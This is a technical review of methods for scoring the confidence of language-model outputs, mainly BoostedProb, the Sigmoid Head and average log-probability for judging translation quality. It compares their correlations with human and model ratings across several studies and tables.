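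Dinh and Niehues also had a larger language model, Qwen2.5 72B, judge the outputs. On Llama 3.3 70B's summaries, BoostedProb's correlation with Qwen's judgments was 0.184, compared with 0.018 for raw probability. On Llama's mathematics answers, BoostedProb's correlation was only 0.053. This suggests that BoostedProb's poor result on summaries was mostly due to scoring them with BARTScore, but that it did fail on mathematics.

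Dinh and Niehues also compared the scores with human ratings of translations from the best and worst systems in a 2022 translation competition. They scored these translations by forced decoding with two multilingual translation models. For English to German, the average correlations with the human ratings were 0.070 for raw probability, 0.161 for entropy and 0.173 for BoostedProb. For Chinese to English, they were 0.182, 0.209 and 0.238. CometKiwi, a scoring model trained on human ratings, reached 0.328 for English to German and 0.385 for Chinese to English.

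With human ratings, BoostedProb still came first among the probability scores, but its lead over entropy was small. If scores and ratings follow bell curves, correlations of 0.173 and 0.238 mean that the higher-scoring of two random translations is also rated higher about 56% and 58% of the time, respectively.

BoostedProb did better on medical text. In their 2026 paper, Dinh and Niehues used Tower to score translations of biomedical texts from English into seven languages. The average correlation with human ratings was 0.098 for raw probability, 0.314 for BoostedProb and 0.197 for CometKiwi. CometKiwi was trained on ratings of competition translations, which these texts didn't resemble. On translations from a 2024 competition, CometKiwi's correlation was 0.377 and BoostedProb's was 0.170.

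### Scoring single words

A user may want to know which words in a translation are wrong, not just whether the whole sentence is poor. Dinh and Niehues tested how well each score identifies wrong words, using English-to-German and English-to-Chinese translations in which people had marked every word as OK or bad. They chose a cut-off for each score on separate data and used the Matthews coefficient, the correlation between two yes-or-no labels, to measure agreement with the human marks.

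When the model that produced the translation also supplied the probabilities, the average agreement was 0.159 for raw probability and 0.189 for BoostedProb. When two other models supplied the probabilities, BoostedProb raised the average by 0.017 and 0.034. A scoring model trained on human labels reached 0.239.

This is a cleaner test of the correction than the sentence scores, because people supplied the labels and the length of the text can't affect the score of a single word. The gains are consistent but small. One reason may be that a low cut-off already allows for some ambiguity. If the program flags only words with a probability below 0.1, for example, "Brief", at 0.19, passes even without the correction.

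Entropy was useless for single words, with an average agreement between −0.108 and 0.013. The entropy at a position is the same whichever word fills it. Dinh and Niehues suspect that entropy works for whole sentences because a mistake early in the text makes the model less certain about what comes next.

Dinh and Niehues also tried simpler ways to choose the dominant tokens. With NLLB, a translation model from Meta, always taking the five most probable tokens gave an agreement of 0.203 in German, compared with 0.204 when searching for a drop in probability. Most of the benefit seems to come from adding up the probabilities of the top tokens, however they are chosen. Dinh and Niehues still prefer their rule because the best fixed number varied between models and a fixed number would sometimes count a token with a tiny probability as dominant.

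### The lowest score beats the average

BoostedProb averages its token scores, but this turned out not to be the best way to combine them. Dinh and Niehues compared four ways of scoring a whole translation:

| Method | Whisper | DeltaLM | Tower | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token score | 0.439 | 0.436 | 0.236 | 0.370 |
| Mean of the token scores | 0.419 | 0.319 | 0.204 | 0.314 |
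| Median of the token scores | 0.272 | 0.253 | 0.147 | 0.224 |
| Number of dominant tokens | 0.107 | 0.315 | 0.216 | 0.213 |

One serious error can ruin a translation but barely change the average over 30 tokens, and it may not change the median at all. Taking the minimum of raw probabilities causes false alarms on good but less common words, and BoostedProb removes many of them. "Brief" now scores 0.97, so the lowest remaining score is more likely to come from a real mistake.

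Dinh and Niehues still used the mean in all their other experiments because they wanted a score that reflects the whole text. Their main results may therefore understate how well the method can work on translation.

### When the options share an error

BoostedProb assumes that tokens that stand out together are good. To see when this fails, Dinh and Niehues ran five sizes of Whisper, from Tiny to Large V3, on the same speech translation test. The correlation for raw probability stayed low at every size. The correlation for BoostedProb rose as the translations got better, but with the weakest models it was lower than for raw probability.

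One of Whisper Tiny's mistakes shows why. A Chinese speaker said that something "has brought us the train, the car, and many other transportation devices". Tiny's whole translation was "There we have it." After "There we", the dominant tokens were "are", "have" and "go", all common English continuations unrelated to trains or cars. BoostedProb adds their probabilities, so it gives "have" a high score.

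The model was choosing among several ways to continue a sentence that was already wrong. Its distribution had the same shape as when Large V3 chose between a comma, "like" and "such as", so it is impossible to tell these cases apart from the distribution alone. The method works when the model's most probable options are usually right. The students' check confirmed this for Large V3 in translation, but not for smaller versions.

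Dinh and Niehues recommend having a stronger model score a weak model's output through forced decoding. A model that can translate the Chinese sentence correctly should give "There" a low probability at the start. This requires running a second model, so the score is no longer a by-product of generating the translation. A user who has a stronger model might also prefer to translate with it.

### Comparing whole outputs

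BoostedProb adds up the probabilities of alternative tokens one step at a time. In the "Brief" example, it counts the 0.34 for "A" as support, although "A" could lead to a different and worse sentence. *Improving the Calibration of Confidence Scores in Text Generation* (Flores, Ernst and Cheung, 2025) compares complete outputs instead. It uses beam search to produce 100 candidates for each input and calculates two scores from their sequence probabilities.

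The ratio score divides the probability of the best candidate by that of a candidate further down the list. A model that gives 100 candidates the same probability has a ratio of 1. If ten good translations share a probability of 0.9 equally and the hundredth candidate has 0.0001, the ratio is 900, even though no translation has a probability above 0.09. Flores and colleagues chose the position of the lower candidate separately for each task. For translation it was near the bottom of the list, between 79 and 99. For questions with short answers it was near the top, presumably because few candidates can be right.

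The other score measures how thin the tail of the distribution is, meaning how little probability goes to the many poor candidates. It rescales the 100 probabilities to sum to one, then adds up their squares. The result is 1 if one candidate has all the probability and 0.01 if all 100 have equal shares. The score still falls when there are more good answers, since two candidates that split the probability equally give 0.5 and four give 0.25. In practice it behaved almost exactly like entropy calculated over the 100 candidates, and the two had the same correlations to three decimal places in all of BART's translation tests.

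Flores and colleagues tested both scores on nine sets of translations, summaries and questions, using two small models, BART and Google's Flan-T5, that they had trained further on each task. At least one of the new scores beat all seven earlier methods on six of the nine sets for BART and four for Flan-T5. For BART's German-to-English translations, the Spearman correlation with quality was 0.028 for average token probability, 0.653 for the ratio and 0.648 for tail thinness. For Flan-T5 on the same task, average token probability did better, at 0.370, against 0.209 for the ratio and 0.190 for tail thinness. Neither new score did well on summaries of CNN news stories, where 100 candidates may be too few to include any bad ones.

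Their measures of quality also have an ambiguity problem, because they all count the words that an output shares with a reference. A good output in different words gets a low score. Flores and colleagues describe a summary of a Manchester football match that had the right gist but scored badly because its style differed from the reference. A summary that repeated a long phrase scored well. Some of the disagreement between confidence and quality in their tests must come from scores like these.

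Looking at whole outputs doesn't solve the problem of shared errors either. Flan-T5 was given a sentence to translate into Filipino, which said that you don't necessarily need a yacht among archipelagos and lakes. It wrote that archipelagos and land do not need a yacht, and both new scores indicated confidence in this translation. Producing 100 candidates also takes far more computation than BoostedProb, which needs only the probabilities from a single output.

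## Scoring each word independently: the Sigmoid Head

BoostedProb corrects a model's probabilities after the model produces them. In January 2026, Dinh and Niehues introduced the Sigmoid Head, which is trained to produce a separate set of scores, one for each token. The model still generates text with its softmax probabilities, and the new scores are used only to judge the text.

### A second output layer

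At each step, a language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state. Its output layer has one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying a token's row by the hidden state gives the raw score that goes into softmax.

The Sigmoid Head is a second output layer with the same shape as the original. Dinh and Niehues start it as a copy of the original layer, then train it with the rest of the model frozen. The head applies the sigmoid function to each raw score separately. In the version built on the translation model Tower, the new layer has 32,007 rows of 4,096 weights, or about 131 million weights, according to its Hugging Face download page, *Sigmoid Head for TowerInstruct-7B-v0.2*. Tower already computes the hidden state to generate its next token, so the extra scores take little computation.

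Training uses the data from the model's own last phase of training and needs no human ratings. At each step, the training program treats the reference's next token as right and draws ten other tokens as examples of wrong ones, called negatives. The loss for the step is

L = −log p(reference token) − sum of log(1 − p(v)) over the ten negatives v

This is low when the reference token scores close to 1 and the negatives score close to 0.

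The program never samples a dominant token as a negative example. It identifies dominant tokens from the original softmax probabilities, using the same rule as BoostedProb. If the reference token is "begin" but "start" is also dominant, the program doesn't label "start" as either right or wrong at that step. "Start" gets its high score from other examples where it is the reference token.

### Why the exclusion matters

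Suppose a token is the reference in a share f of similar steps, and the program draws it as a negative r times per step on average. Its average loss is −f log p − r log(1 − p), which is lowest at

p = f ÷ (f + r)

If every token except the reference is a negative, r is 1 − f and the best score is f, so "begin" again gets 0.6 and "start" gets 0.4. If the program never draws the token as a negative, r is 0 and the best score is 1, no matter how small f is.

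Three invented cases, all with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, show how much a token's best score depends on the choice of negatives. The comma is right 40% of the time at its step and makes up 5% of the training text. "Begin" is right 60% of the time at its step and makes up 0.01% of the training text. The third word is unsuitable and isn't dominant, but it appears in 1% of references at its step and makes up 1% of the training text.

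| Negatives | Comma | "begin" | Unsuitable word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every other token | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| Ten at random | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Ten, drawn by frequency | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| Ten, drawn by frequency, no dominant tokens | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

Random draws rarely pick any particular token, so even the unsuitable word can score 0.97. Drawing by frequency lowers that word's score, but it also lowers the scores of correct common tokens, such as the comma. Excluding the dominant tokens returns the comma's score to 1 and leaves the unsuitable word at 0.09.

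The formula also explains how the head can give high scores to good words with low probabilities. Tower gave "Budgetary" a probability of 0.01 where "Budget" had 0.52, but its Sigmoid Head scored the whole translation at 0.98. If "Budgetary" makes up one token in 100,000 of the training text, r is about 0.0001 and the best score is 0.99, whether or not the word is dominant.

The same arithmetic can also give high scores to rare words that are wrong. If "raccoons" were the reference in 2% of the steps with a similar hidden state, an ideally trained head would score it above 0.99 too. Except for the dominant tokens, such a head measures whether a word is much more likely here than in text generally, which is true of many wrong words.

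The exclusion rule relies on the softmax layer, so the new layer repeats the old one's errors about which tokens are plausible. In the invented bad text of 20 tokens, the wrong word had a probability of 0.05 and was dominant because everything below it was near zero, so the program would never draw it as a negative there. If references contain the word there 5% of the time, the score that best fits the training data is 1, and the head misses the error just as BoostedProb does.

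When a dominant token is never the reference, f and r are both zero, and training at that step has no direct effect on its score. The score then depends on the copied weights and on training at other steps. Each token has a single row of weights for all contexts, so drawing "raccoons" as a negative elsewhere can lower its score here too. A trained head may therefore detect some errors that the formula would miss.

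Tomov and colleagues proved that no score calculated from the probabilities alone can separate ambiguity from ignorance. Their proof doesn't cover the Sigmoid Head, which works from the hidden state. *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Evidence* (2025) also goes beyond the probabilities, but more simply, by using the size of the raw scores before softmax. It treats several high scores as a sign that the model knows several suitable answers, and low scores for every word as a sign of ignorance. The method needs no extra training, but it relies on the overall level of the raw scores. Ordinary training does little to fix that level, because adding the same number to every score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged.

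### Noise-contrastive estimation and SCONES

Researchers first replaced softmax with the sigmoid to save time. Softmax has to add up a term for every word in the vocabulary at every training step. Mnih and Teh (2012), in *A fast and simple algorithm for training neural probabilistic language models*, avoided this with noise-contrastive estimation, a recent technique from statistics. For each real next word, the program draws k "noise" words from a known distribution, and the model learns to tell the real word from the noise. The chance that a given word is real is

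P(real) = P(word in this context) ÷ (P(word in this context) + k × P(word as noise))

This is f/(f + r) again, where r is k times the word's share of the noise. Mnih and Teh trained small models on 930,000 words of English. With 25 noise words per real word, the models reached a perplexity of 163.1 in 1.5 hours, compared with 163.5 in 21 hours for ordinary training. Those noise words came from a distribution that favoured common words. When every word was equally likely to be noise, perplexity was worse, at 195.1.

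Noise-contrastive estimation doesn't help with ambiguity, because it is designed to recover the ordinary probabilities. The program knows how often it draws each word as noise, so it can correct for this and recover the 0.6 for "begin". Dyer (2014), in *Notes on Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling*, explains that a popular simplification called negative sampling omits this correction, so its scores no longer match the word probabilities, and he therefore advises against using it to train language models. The Sigmoid Head's loss has this simplified form, which is acceptable because a quality score doesn't need to match how often people write a word.

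Stahlberg and Kumar (2022), in *Jam or Cream First?*, used sigmoid outputs to deal with ambiguity itself. They trained translation models from scratch with a loss called SCONES, which treats every token except the reference as a negative but multiplies that part of the loss by a weight α. This makes r equal to α(1 − f), so the best score is

p = f ÷ (f + α(1 − f))

With α at 1, "begin" and "start" are back at 0.6 and 0.4. With α at 0.2, they rise to 0.88 and 0.77, while a wrong word that appears in 1% of references only rises from 0.01 to 0.05.

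Stahlberg and Kumar wanted to improve translations rather than quality scores, but one of their experiments is relevant to whether probability tracks quality. They used exact search to find each model's most probable translation and compared it with the output of ordinary beam search. They measured quality with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 based on the word sequences it shares with a reference translation.

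For German to English, the softmax model scored 39.6 with beam search but only 23.7 with exact search, because its most probable translations were too short. A long sentence usually has many good translations that share the probability, but there is only one empty translation. With SCONES and α at 0.2, beam search scored 39.3 and exact search 39.1. With α close to 1, exact search did about as badly as it did with softmax. The improvement therefore came from giving less weight to the negatives, as switching to the sigmoid was not enough on its own.

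They then used an old statistical translation system to turn German sentences into artificial "English", and varied the ambiguity directly by changing how random the choice and order of words were. As the randomness increased, the most probable translations got much worse under softmax and under SCONES with α at 1, but far less so under SCONES with α at 0.2. This is good evidence that ambiguity was the cause, since nothing else about the task changed.

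The ordinary BLEU gains are weaker evidence. When Stahlberg and Kumar tuned α separately for each language pair, SCONES improved BLEU by about 1% to 9%. But for English to Finnish, the best α was 1, and BLEU still rose from 18.5 to 19.5 when the model picked the top token at each step. At that setting, the token scores that minimize the training loss are the same as softmax's, so something other than ambiguity must explain the gain.

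The problem also arises in image classification. *Multi-Label Learning from Single Positive Labels* (2021) trains classifiers on pictures that show several things but have only one confirmed label. Treating all the other labels as wrong is nearly always correct, but the few mistakes reduce performance significantly. One of the paper's remedies is to give these assumed negatives less weight, as in SCONES. The Sigmoid Head instead leaves out the negatives that are likely to be mistakes.

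### Testing the explanation

If ambiguity-induced underconfidence comes from both softmax and the marking of good alternatives as wrong, replacing only softmax should achieve little. Dinh and Niehues tested this by training several versions of the head with different negatives. They used DeltaLM and a translation model with only 62 million parameters, called Transformer Base. The models translated English into German, and the figures are correlations with the quality of their translations on two test sets, one of web text (ParaCrawl) and one from a 2022 competition (WMT22):

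| Score | Transformer Base, web | Transformer Base, 2022 | DeltaLM, web | DeltaLM, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 0.155 | 0.199 | 0.131 | 0.165 |
| Sigmoid, random negatives | 0.123 | 0.163 | 0.141 | 0.209 |
| Sigmoid, negatives by frequency | 0.304 | 0.521 | 0.142 | 0.209 |
| The same, no dominant tokens | 0.380 | 0.588 | 0.394 | 0.508 |
| Sigmoid, negatives by softmax probability | 0.197 | 0.441 | 0.126 | 0.357 |
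| The same, no dominant tokens | 0.326 | 0.580 | 0.239 | 0.467 |
| BoostedProb | 0.235 | 0.367 | 0.218 | 0.291 |

With random negatives, the Sigmoid Head did worse than softmax for Transformer Base and only slightly better for DeltaLM. It gave translations of every quality scores close to 1, as expected from the formula.

Excluding the dominant tokens raised the correlation in all eight comparisons, by 0.15 on average. For DeltaLM on web text, it rose from 0.142 to 0.394. This supports the explanation better than any comparison with softmax could, because both versions were otherwise trained identically, with the same sigmoid outputs, data and number of negatives.

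Drawing negatives by softmax probability most directly recreates the old problem. When "start" is the reference, the program almost certainly draws "begin", so r is at least 0.4 and the best score for "begin" is at most 0.6. Dinh and Niehues found that many good translations still got low scores from this version.

The formula doesn't explain all the results in the table. Drawing by frequency nearly doubled Transformer Base's correlation on web text compared with softmax, but for DeltaLM it was no better than drawing at random. The tests covered only one language pair and two small models.

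For these two models, Dinh and Niehues used a mixture of frequency and flattened softmax probabilities, again without dominant tokens. They chose it by comparing versions on the same test sets they report results for. This can't have inflated the results much, since the mixture scored within 0.01 of the version that uses frequency alone.

### Results on translation

When models judged their own translations, the head did far better than softmax probability and usually better than BoostedProb:

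| Model and task | Softmax | BoostedProb | Sigmoid Head | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower, English to German | 0.148 | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.562 |
| Tower, average of nine languages | 0.160 | 0.455 | 0.482 | 0.560 |
| OLMo, English to German | 0.195 | 0.398 | 0.606 | 0.588 |
| OLMo, English to Spanish | 0.209 | 0.508 | 0.672 | 0.613 |
| DeltaLM, English to German | 0.165 | 0.291 | 0.515 | 0.634 |
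| Transformer Base, English to German | 0.199 | 0.367 | 0.586 | 0.722 |

The Tower and OLMo results come from the 2024 competition (WMT24), and the others from the 2022 one. OLMo is a general-purpose model with one billion parameters that its developers didn't intend for translation.

For Tower, the Sigmoid Head's average lead over BoostedProb is only 0.027, and BoostedProb did better for Spanish (0.446 against 0.415) and Korean (0.595 against 0.566). For the three smaller models, the lead is between 0.15 and 0.22. This is somewhat surprising, because the head depends on dominant tokens, which should be less reliable in a weak model. The head may be correcting some of their errors with information from the hidden state.

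Part of the gain over softmax may be due to length rather than ambiguity. Dinh and Niehues score a translation by multiplying its token scores, which penalises longer translations under softmax. Sigmoid scores are mostly so close to 1 that length hardly matters. On the download page, for example, the 13 scores for a correct German sentence about a cat on a mat are all at least 0.9897, and their product is about 0.985. Average log-probability would have been a fairer baseline than the softmax product, but the comparison doesn't include it.

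Two common alternatives did worse than the Sigmoid Head on English to German. Sampling ten translations and computing the entropy from their softmax probabilities gave correlations of 0.093 for Tower and 0.106 for OLMo. Asking the models whether their translations were good gave 0.293 and 0.093. Computing the ten-sample entropy from the head's scores instead of softmax probabilities raised the correlations to 0.441 and 0.552, but scoring a single translation with the head still gave higher correlations and takes far less computation.

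The quality figures for models' own translations come from XCOMET, the scoring model that sees a reference, and not from people. XCOMET belongs to the same family as CometKiwi, so it probably makes CometKiwi look better than it is. It's therefore worth looking at the tests in which the models scored other systems' translations by forced decoding and people had rated those translations:

| Model and test | Softmax | BoostedProb | Sigmoid Head | CometKiwi |
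|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower, 2024 competition, four languages | 0.058 | 0.170 | 0.217 | 0.377 |
| Tower, biomedical text, seven languages | 0.098 | 0.314 | 0.325 | 0.197 |
| DeltaLM, 2022 competition, German | 0.081 | 0.141 | 0.201 | 0.365 |
| Transformer Base, 2022 competition, German | 0.076 | 0.131 | 0.166 | 0.365 |

The Sigmoid Head beat BoostedProb for all four languages in the 2024 competition. Its average correlation of 0.217 is still too low for judging single translations.

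On biomedical text, the two methods performed almost equally well on average. BoostedProb did better for German (0.450 against 0.441), Italian (0.343 against 0.268) and Russian (0.301 against 0.300). The Sigmoid Head's average was higher only because of Chinese, where it scored 0.316 and BoostedProb scored 0.223.

Like BoostedProb, the head beat CometKiwi here, probably because CometKiwi learned from ratings of a different kind of text. The test set comes from research reported in *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains* (Zouhar, Ding and colleagues, 2024), which supports this explanation. Linguists with medical experience made about 25,000 judgments of translated research abstracts. On these texts, scoring models trained on competition ratings lost much of their advantage over simple word matching.

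Training on a modest number of new ratings recovers some of that loss. When Zouhar and colleagues added 1,000 human ratings of medical translations to the training data of COMET, a relative of CometKiwi that uses a reference translation, its rank correlation with human ratings rose from 0.287 to 0.313, and with 6,000 it reached 0.328. The Sigmoid Head is therefore most useful in fields where nobody has collected ratings or plans to.

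### Paraphrases, questions and single words

Dinh and Niehues also tested the head on tasks where an output is either right or wrong. For these tasks, they reported binary cross-entropy instead of correlations. This is −log(score) for a right output and −log(1 − score) for a wrong one, averaged over all outputs. Lower is better, and scoring every output 0.5 gives 0.693.

| Task | Model | Softmax | BoostedProb | Sigmoid Head |
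|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own paraphrases, English | Tower | 11.668 | 1.925 | 1.056 |
| Own paraphrases, French | Tower | 8.847 | 1.256 | 0.325 |
| Given paraphrases, English | Tower | 10.835 | 6.858 | 4.546 |
| Given paraphrases, French | Tower | 9.977 | 6.297 | 1.849 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | OLMo | 12.802 | 0.843 | 0.642 |
| Questions (TruthfulQA) | OLMo | 9.424 | 6.219 | 1.698 |

The Sigmoid Head had the lowest loss in every test, including the paraphrase tests in other languages. But the loss depends heavily on the scale of the scores, and the product of many probabilities is usually close to zero. A correct solution of 100 tokens with a probability of 0.88 each has a product of about 0.000003 and a loss of 12.8. Softmax would get a loss of this size on long correct answers even if it ranked every correct answer above every wrong one. Rescaling the products with a fitted curve would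 reduce the loss without changing the ranking.

These results show that the head's scores are on a more usable scale, but not whether the head is better at separating right answers from wrong ones. An AUROC for each method would have measured that.

The head's own losses are also less impressive when compared with those of a constant score. On mathematics, its loss of 0.642 is only slightly below the 0.693 from always answering 0.5. If OLMo solved 65% of the problems, always answering 0.65 would give 0.647. If 90% of the French paraphrases were good, always answering 0.9 would match the head's loss of 0.325 without any ability to tell good paraphrases from bad ones.

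The head did worse than always answering 0.5 on all the given paraphrases and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with popular falsehoods. The dependence on dominant tokens may partly explain the TruthfulQA result. Popular falsehoods are common in training text, so their words are likely to be dominant tokens, which the program doesn't draw as negatives.

Qwen2.5 72B, a larger language model, labelled the models' own answers and paraphrases, and it could see the correct answers for mathematics and TruthfulQA. This is probably safer than counting the words an output shares with a reference. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) found that labels based on word overlap depend on length, which can make a score that also depends on length look better or worse than it is. People labelled the given paraphrases. The head's losses on these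 were between 1.8 and 4.5, much higher than on the models' own paraphrases in the same languages.

Cross-entropy is fairer for single words, because their scores aren't products of probabilities that shrink with length. On English-to-German translations in which people had marked each word as OK or bad, DeltaLM's loss was 1.362 with softmax, 0.829 with BoostedProb and 0.329 with the Sigmoid Head. A scoring model trained on human labels had a loss of 0.332. With Transformer Base, the Sigmoid Head's loss was higher, at 0.513. These results also lack a baseline that gives every word the same score, which could have a low loss because most words in a translation are usually fine.

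### Costs and larger models

The second output layer takes up memory. It increased the parameter count by 1.9% in Tower, 9.7% in Transformer Base, 20.6% in OLMo and 30.8% in DeltaLM, which has a large vocabulary for its size. The proportion is much smaller in big models. Dinh and Niehues calculate that the output layer makes up only 0.265% of the 235 billion parameters in Qwen3-235B, an open model.

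The largest model tested was Tower, with seven billion parameters, so these experiments don't show whether the method works as well on larger models. Dinh and Niehues wanted to train each head on the same data as its model, but few developers publish their training data. The head also needs the model's hidden states, so customers who pay for access to a closed model can't add one themselves.

To save computation, Dinh and Niehues trained the heads for Tower and OLMo only on data from the final phase, in which a model learns to follow instructions. They suggest that training on the much larger body of text from the first phase could help more, because that text contains many more examples of the same thing worded differently.

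However, training the whole model this way might be a mistake. *Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition* (2026) trains models to predict a group of upcoming tokens together, so several tokens are correct at once. In that setting, binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for sigmoid outputs, did significantly worse than a version of the softmax loss, and even worse than ordinary training. A Sigmoid Head doesn't have to generate text, so it could still learn from the first phase's data while a softmax loss trains the rest of the model.

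## Machine translation scored by average log-probability

In most of Dinh and Niehues's translation tests, a model's raw probability correlated with quality at between 0.1 and 0.2. Other researchers have measured correlations of 0.5 or even 0.6 for average log-probability, which uses the same token probabilities. These higher correlations are the strongest evidence that likelihood tracks quality, and they cast some doubt on how much of raw probability's poor performance is due to ambiguity.

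### Six language pairs

In 2020, Fomicheva and colleagues trained translation systems for six language pairs and used them to translate sentences from Wikipedia. They then compared several confidence scores with the marks that professional translators gave the translations. These are the Pearson correlations, with the sign of entropy reversed so that higher is better throughout:

| Language pair | Middle half of the marks | Average log-probability | Entropy | Log-probability with dropout | Scoring model trained on ratings |
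|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romanian to English | 50–92 | 0.647 | 0.613 | 0.693 | 0.763 |
| Estonian to English | 41–89 | 0.486 | 0.421 | 0.642 | 0.635 |
| Nepali to English | 23–49 | 0.482 | 0.528 | 0.558 | 0.546 |
| Sinhala to English | 26–78 | 0.399 | 0.457 | 0.460 | 0.473 |
| English to Chinese | 59–79 | 0.257 | 0.251 | 0.321 | 0.371 |
| English to German | 81–93 | 0.208 | 0.147 | 0.259 | 0.273 |

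The scoring model in the last column was trained on 7,000 rated translations for each language pair. Average log-probability needed no ratings, yet it beat PredEst, another trained scoring model, on five of the six pairs.

The correlations were lowest for German and Chinese, where the marks varied least. The middle half of the marks covers 42 points for Romanian but only 12 for German. Under a standard formula for the effect of a narrower range, this difference alone would lower the Romanian correlation from 0.647 to about 0.23, close to the 0.208 measured for German. The formula also works for Nepali (0.46 predicted, 0.48 measured) but not for Sinhala (0.72 predicted, 0.40 measured). Fomicheva and colleagues suggest that the Sinhala system's probabilities were a poor guide to quality because the system was a larger network trained on little data.

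Dropout, which switches off a random part of the network, improved the scores for all six language pairs. Fomicheva and colleagues scored each translation 30 times with dropout on and averaged the results. Their Estonian system had translated a sentence about fishing in Lake Tanganyika as "There is a silver thread and candle from Tanzeri." When they translated the sentence again with dropout on, the results varied widely, and one mentioned a coffin. The versions of a good translation differed only in small ways, such as "gap" instead of "split".

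Dropout doesn't correct for ambiguity, since "begin" and "start" still share the probability no matter how many times the program repeats the calculation. The large gain for Estonian therefore suggests that overconfidence was a bigger problem there. Plain log-probability was also almost the same for familiar text (−0.440) as for the Wikipedia sentences least like the training data (−0.445).

The probabilities from a better translation system aren't always a better guide to the quality of its translations. As Fomicheva and colleagues kept training the Estonian system, translation quality levelled off while the correlation between probability and quality fell. They attribute this to the model lowering its training loss by assigning higher probability to words it already predicted correctly.

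### Scoring other systems' translations

All these systems scored their own translations. Prism, which Thompson and Post introduced in 2020, uses a multilingual translation model to score translations from any system by forced decoding.

Dinh and Niehues tested two models, including the original Prism, on the best and worst systems from the 2022 competition. For English to German, Prism's raw probability correlated with human ratings at 0.020 for the best system and 0.130 for the worst. For Chinese to English, the correlations were 0.205 and 0.285. CometKiwi's correlations were also lower for the best systems, so the low figures may partly reflect a lack of variation in quality.

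Wu and Monz (2025), in *UvA-MT at WMT25 Evaluation Task*, got much better results from the same basic technique. They gave versions of Tower the source text and a translation, and scored the translation by its average log-probability. The test set had about 1,000 English-to-German segments in which expert translators had marked the errors. The Spearman correlation with the experts' scores was between about 0.515 and 0.54.

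Wu and Monz had trained these models further on 400 to 2,000 translations per language. For each source sentence, they generated 16 translations with GPT-4o-mini and used CometKiwi-XXL, a larger relative of CometKiwi, to select the best one. Training on more data raised the correlation from the bottom of the range to the top, though not for every language. Most of the correlation was already present with 400 examples. The training used ordinary cross-entropy, with nothing added to make likelihood match quality.

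### Training likelihood to match quality

Wu, Lei and Monz (2025), in *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs*, trained models to give better translations higher probabilities. They call this calibration, although the aim is for probability to correlate with quality, which is not the usual meaning of the term.

For each English sentence, the program takes a set of k translations, 16 in the main experiments. It computes the log-probability z of each translation under the model being trained and gets a quality score q from CometKiwi-XXL. The main part of the loss is the negative Pearson correlation between the two:

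L = −(1/k) × sum of [(z − mean of z) ÷ (standard deviation of z)] × [(q − mean of q) ÷ (standard deviation of q)]

Here is an invented example with four translations:

| Translation | Quality | Log-probability before training | Log-probability after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | −4 | −3 |
| B | 0.8 | −5 | −4 |
| C | 0.7 | −3 | −5 |
| D | 0.6 | −6 | −6 |

Before training, the correlation is 0.4, so the loss is −0.4. After training, the log-probabilities rise and fall with quality and the correlation is 1, so the loss is at its minimum of −1.

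Subtracting 100 from every log-probability wouldn't change this loss, but it would make all four translations practically impossible. Wu and colleagues therefore add the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the best translation, which keeps its probability up.

The training used only 2,009 English sentences, and it improved the translations themselves. For the strongest version of Tower tested, the average XCOMET score over nine languages rose from 86.7 to 89.4. People also rated the trained model's version higher for 106 of 200 English-to-Chinese translations and lower for 32, and the average mark rose from 4.77 to 5.49 out of 6. These ratings make it unlikely that the model had merely learned to get high scores from CometKiwi-XXL.

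The training also improved likelihood as a quality score. For English to German, the average log-probability of the trained 13-billion-parameter Tower correlated more strongly with the experts' scores than the 2022 version of CometKiwi did. But the scale on Wu and colleagues' chart ends at 0.59, so the gain in correlation over the best ordinarily fine-tuned model can't have been much more than 0.05.

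Wu and colleagues point out that their method used no human ratings, but it relied on them indirectly, because the training scores came from CometKiwi-XXL, which was itself trained on human ratings. It's less surprising that a model trained on these scores can beat the 2022 CometKiwi, since CometKiwi-XXL is larger and newer. The method may also share CometKiwi's weaknesses, such as poor results on biomedical text.

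Wu and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that a good translation system should "know" what a good translation is. Increasing model size from 7 to 13 billion parameters generally improved the translations but hardly changed the models' ability to judge them, and the Estonian system got worse at judging with more training.

### Why the reported correlations differ

Much of the difference probably comes from how researchers combine the token probabilities. Fomicheva et al. and Wu and Monz use the average log-probability. In the first version of their 2025 paper, Dinh and Niehues use the product of the probabilities as their baseline.

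In the published version, Dinh and Niehues write only that the baseline uses the probability of the output tokens. But the figures for Whisper's translations and DeltaLM's English-to-German translations are identical to those in the first version, so at least these are almost certainly still based on the product of the token probabilities. In their 2026 paper, Dinh and Niehues multiply the Sigmoid Head's token scores, and the softmax figures for DeltaLM again match those in the first version. They don't state in any of the papers how they combined Tower's softmax probabilities, though they probably multiplied them. The example on the Sigmoid Head's Hugging Face page averages the token scores instead.

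The product of the token probabilities is a particularly bad score to use with Pearson correlation, because a few short translations account for nearly all of its variation. With an average log-probability of −0.3 per token, a 15-token translation has a total log-probability of −4.5, or a probability of 0.011, while a 35-token translation has a total of −10.5, or a probability of 0.00003.

We can estimate how much this conversion alone lowers the correlation. Suppose total log-probability and quality both follow bell curves with a correlation of r, and the log-probabilities have a standard deviation of σ. The correlation between the probability itself and quality is then

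r × σ ÷ √(e^(σ²) − 1)

If r is 0.5, this comes to 0.38 when σ is 1, 0.14 when σ is 2 and 0.02 when σ is 3. σ can easily reach 2 when translations differ in length by 20 tokens. So a score that ranks translations fairly well can have a correlation like the one Dinh and Niehues report, even without any ambiguity. Spearman correlation would avoid this problem, but length would still affect the ranking.

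The studies also differ in other ways. These are their results for English to German:

| Study | Model | Score | Translations | Quality judged by | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fomicheva and colleagues | Their own system | Average log-probability | Model's own | People | 0.208 (Pearson) |
| Dinh and Niehues, 2025 | Tower | Probably a product | Model's own | XCOMET | 0.158 (Pearson) |
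| Dinh and Niehues, 2026 | Tower | Probably a product | Model's own | XCOMET | 0.148 (Pearson) |
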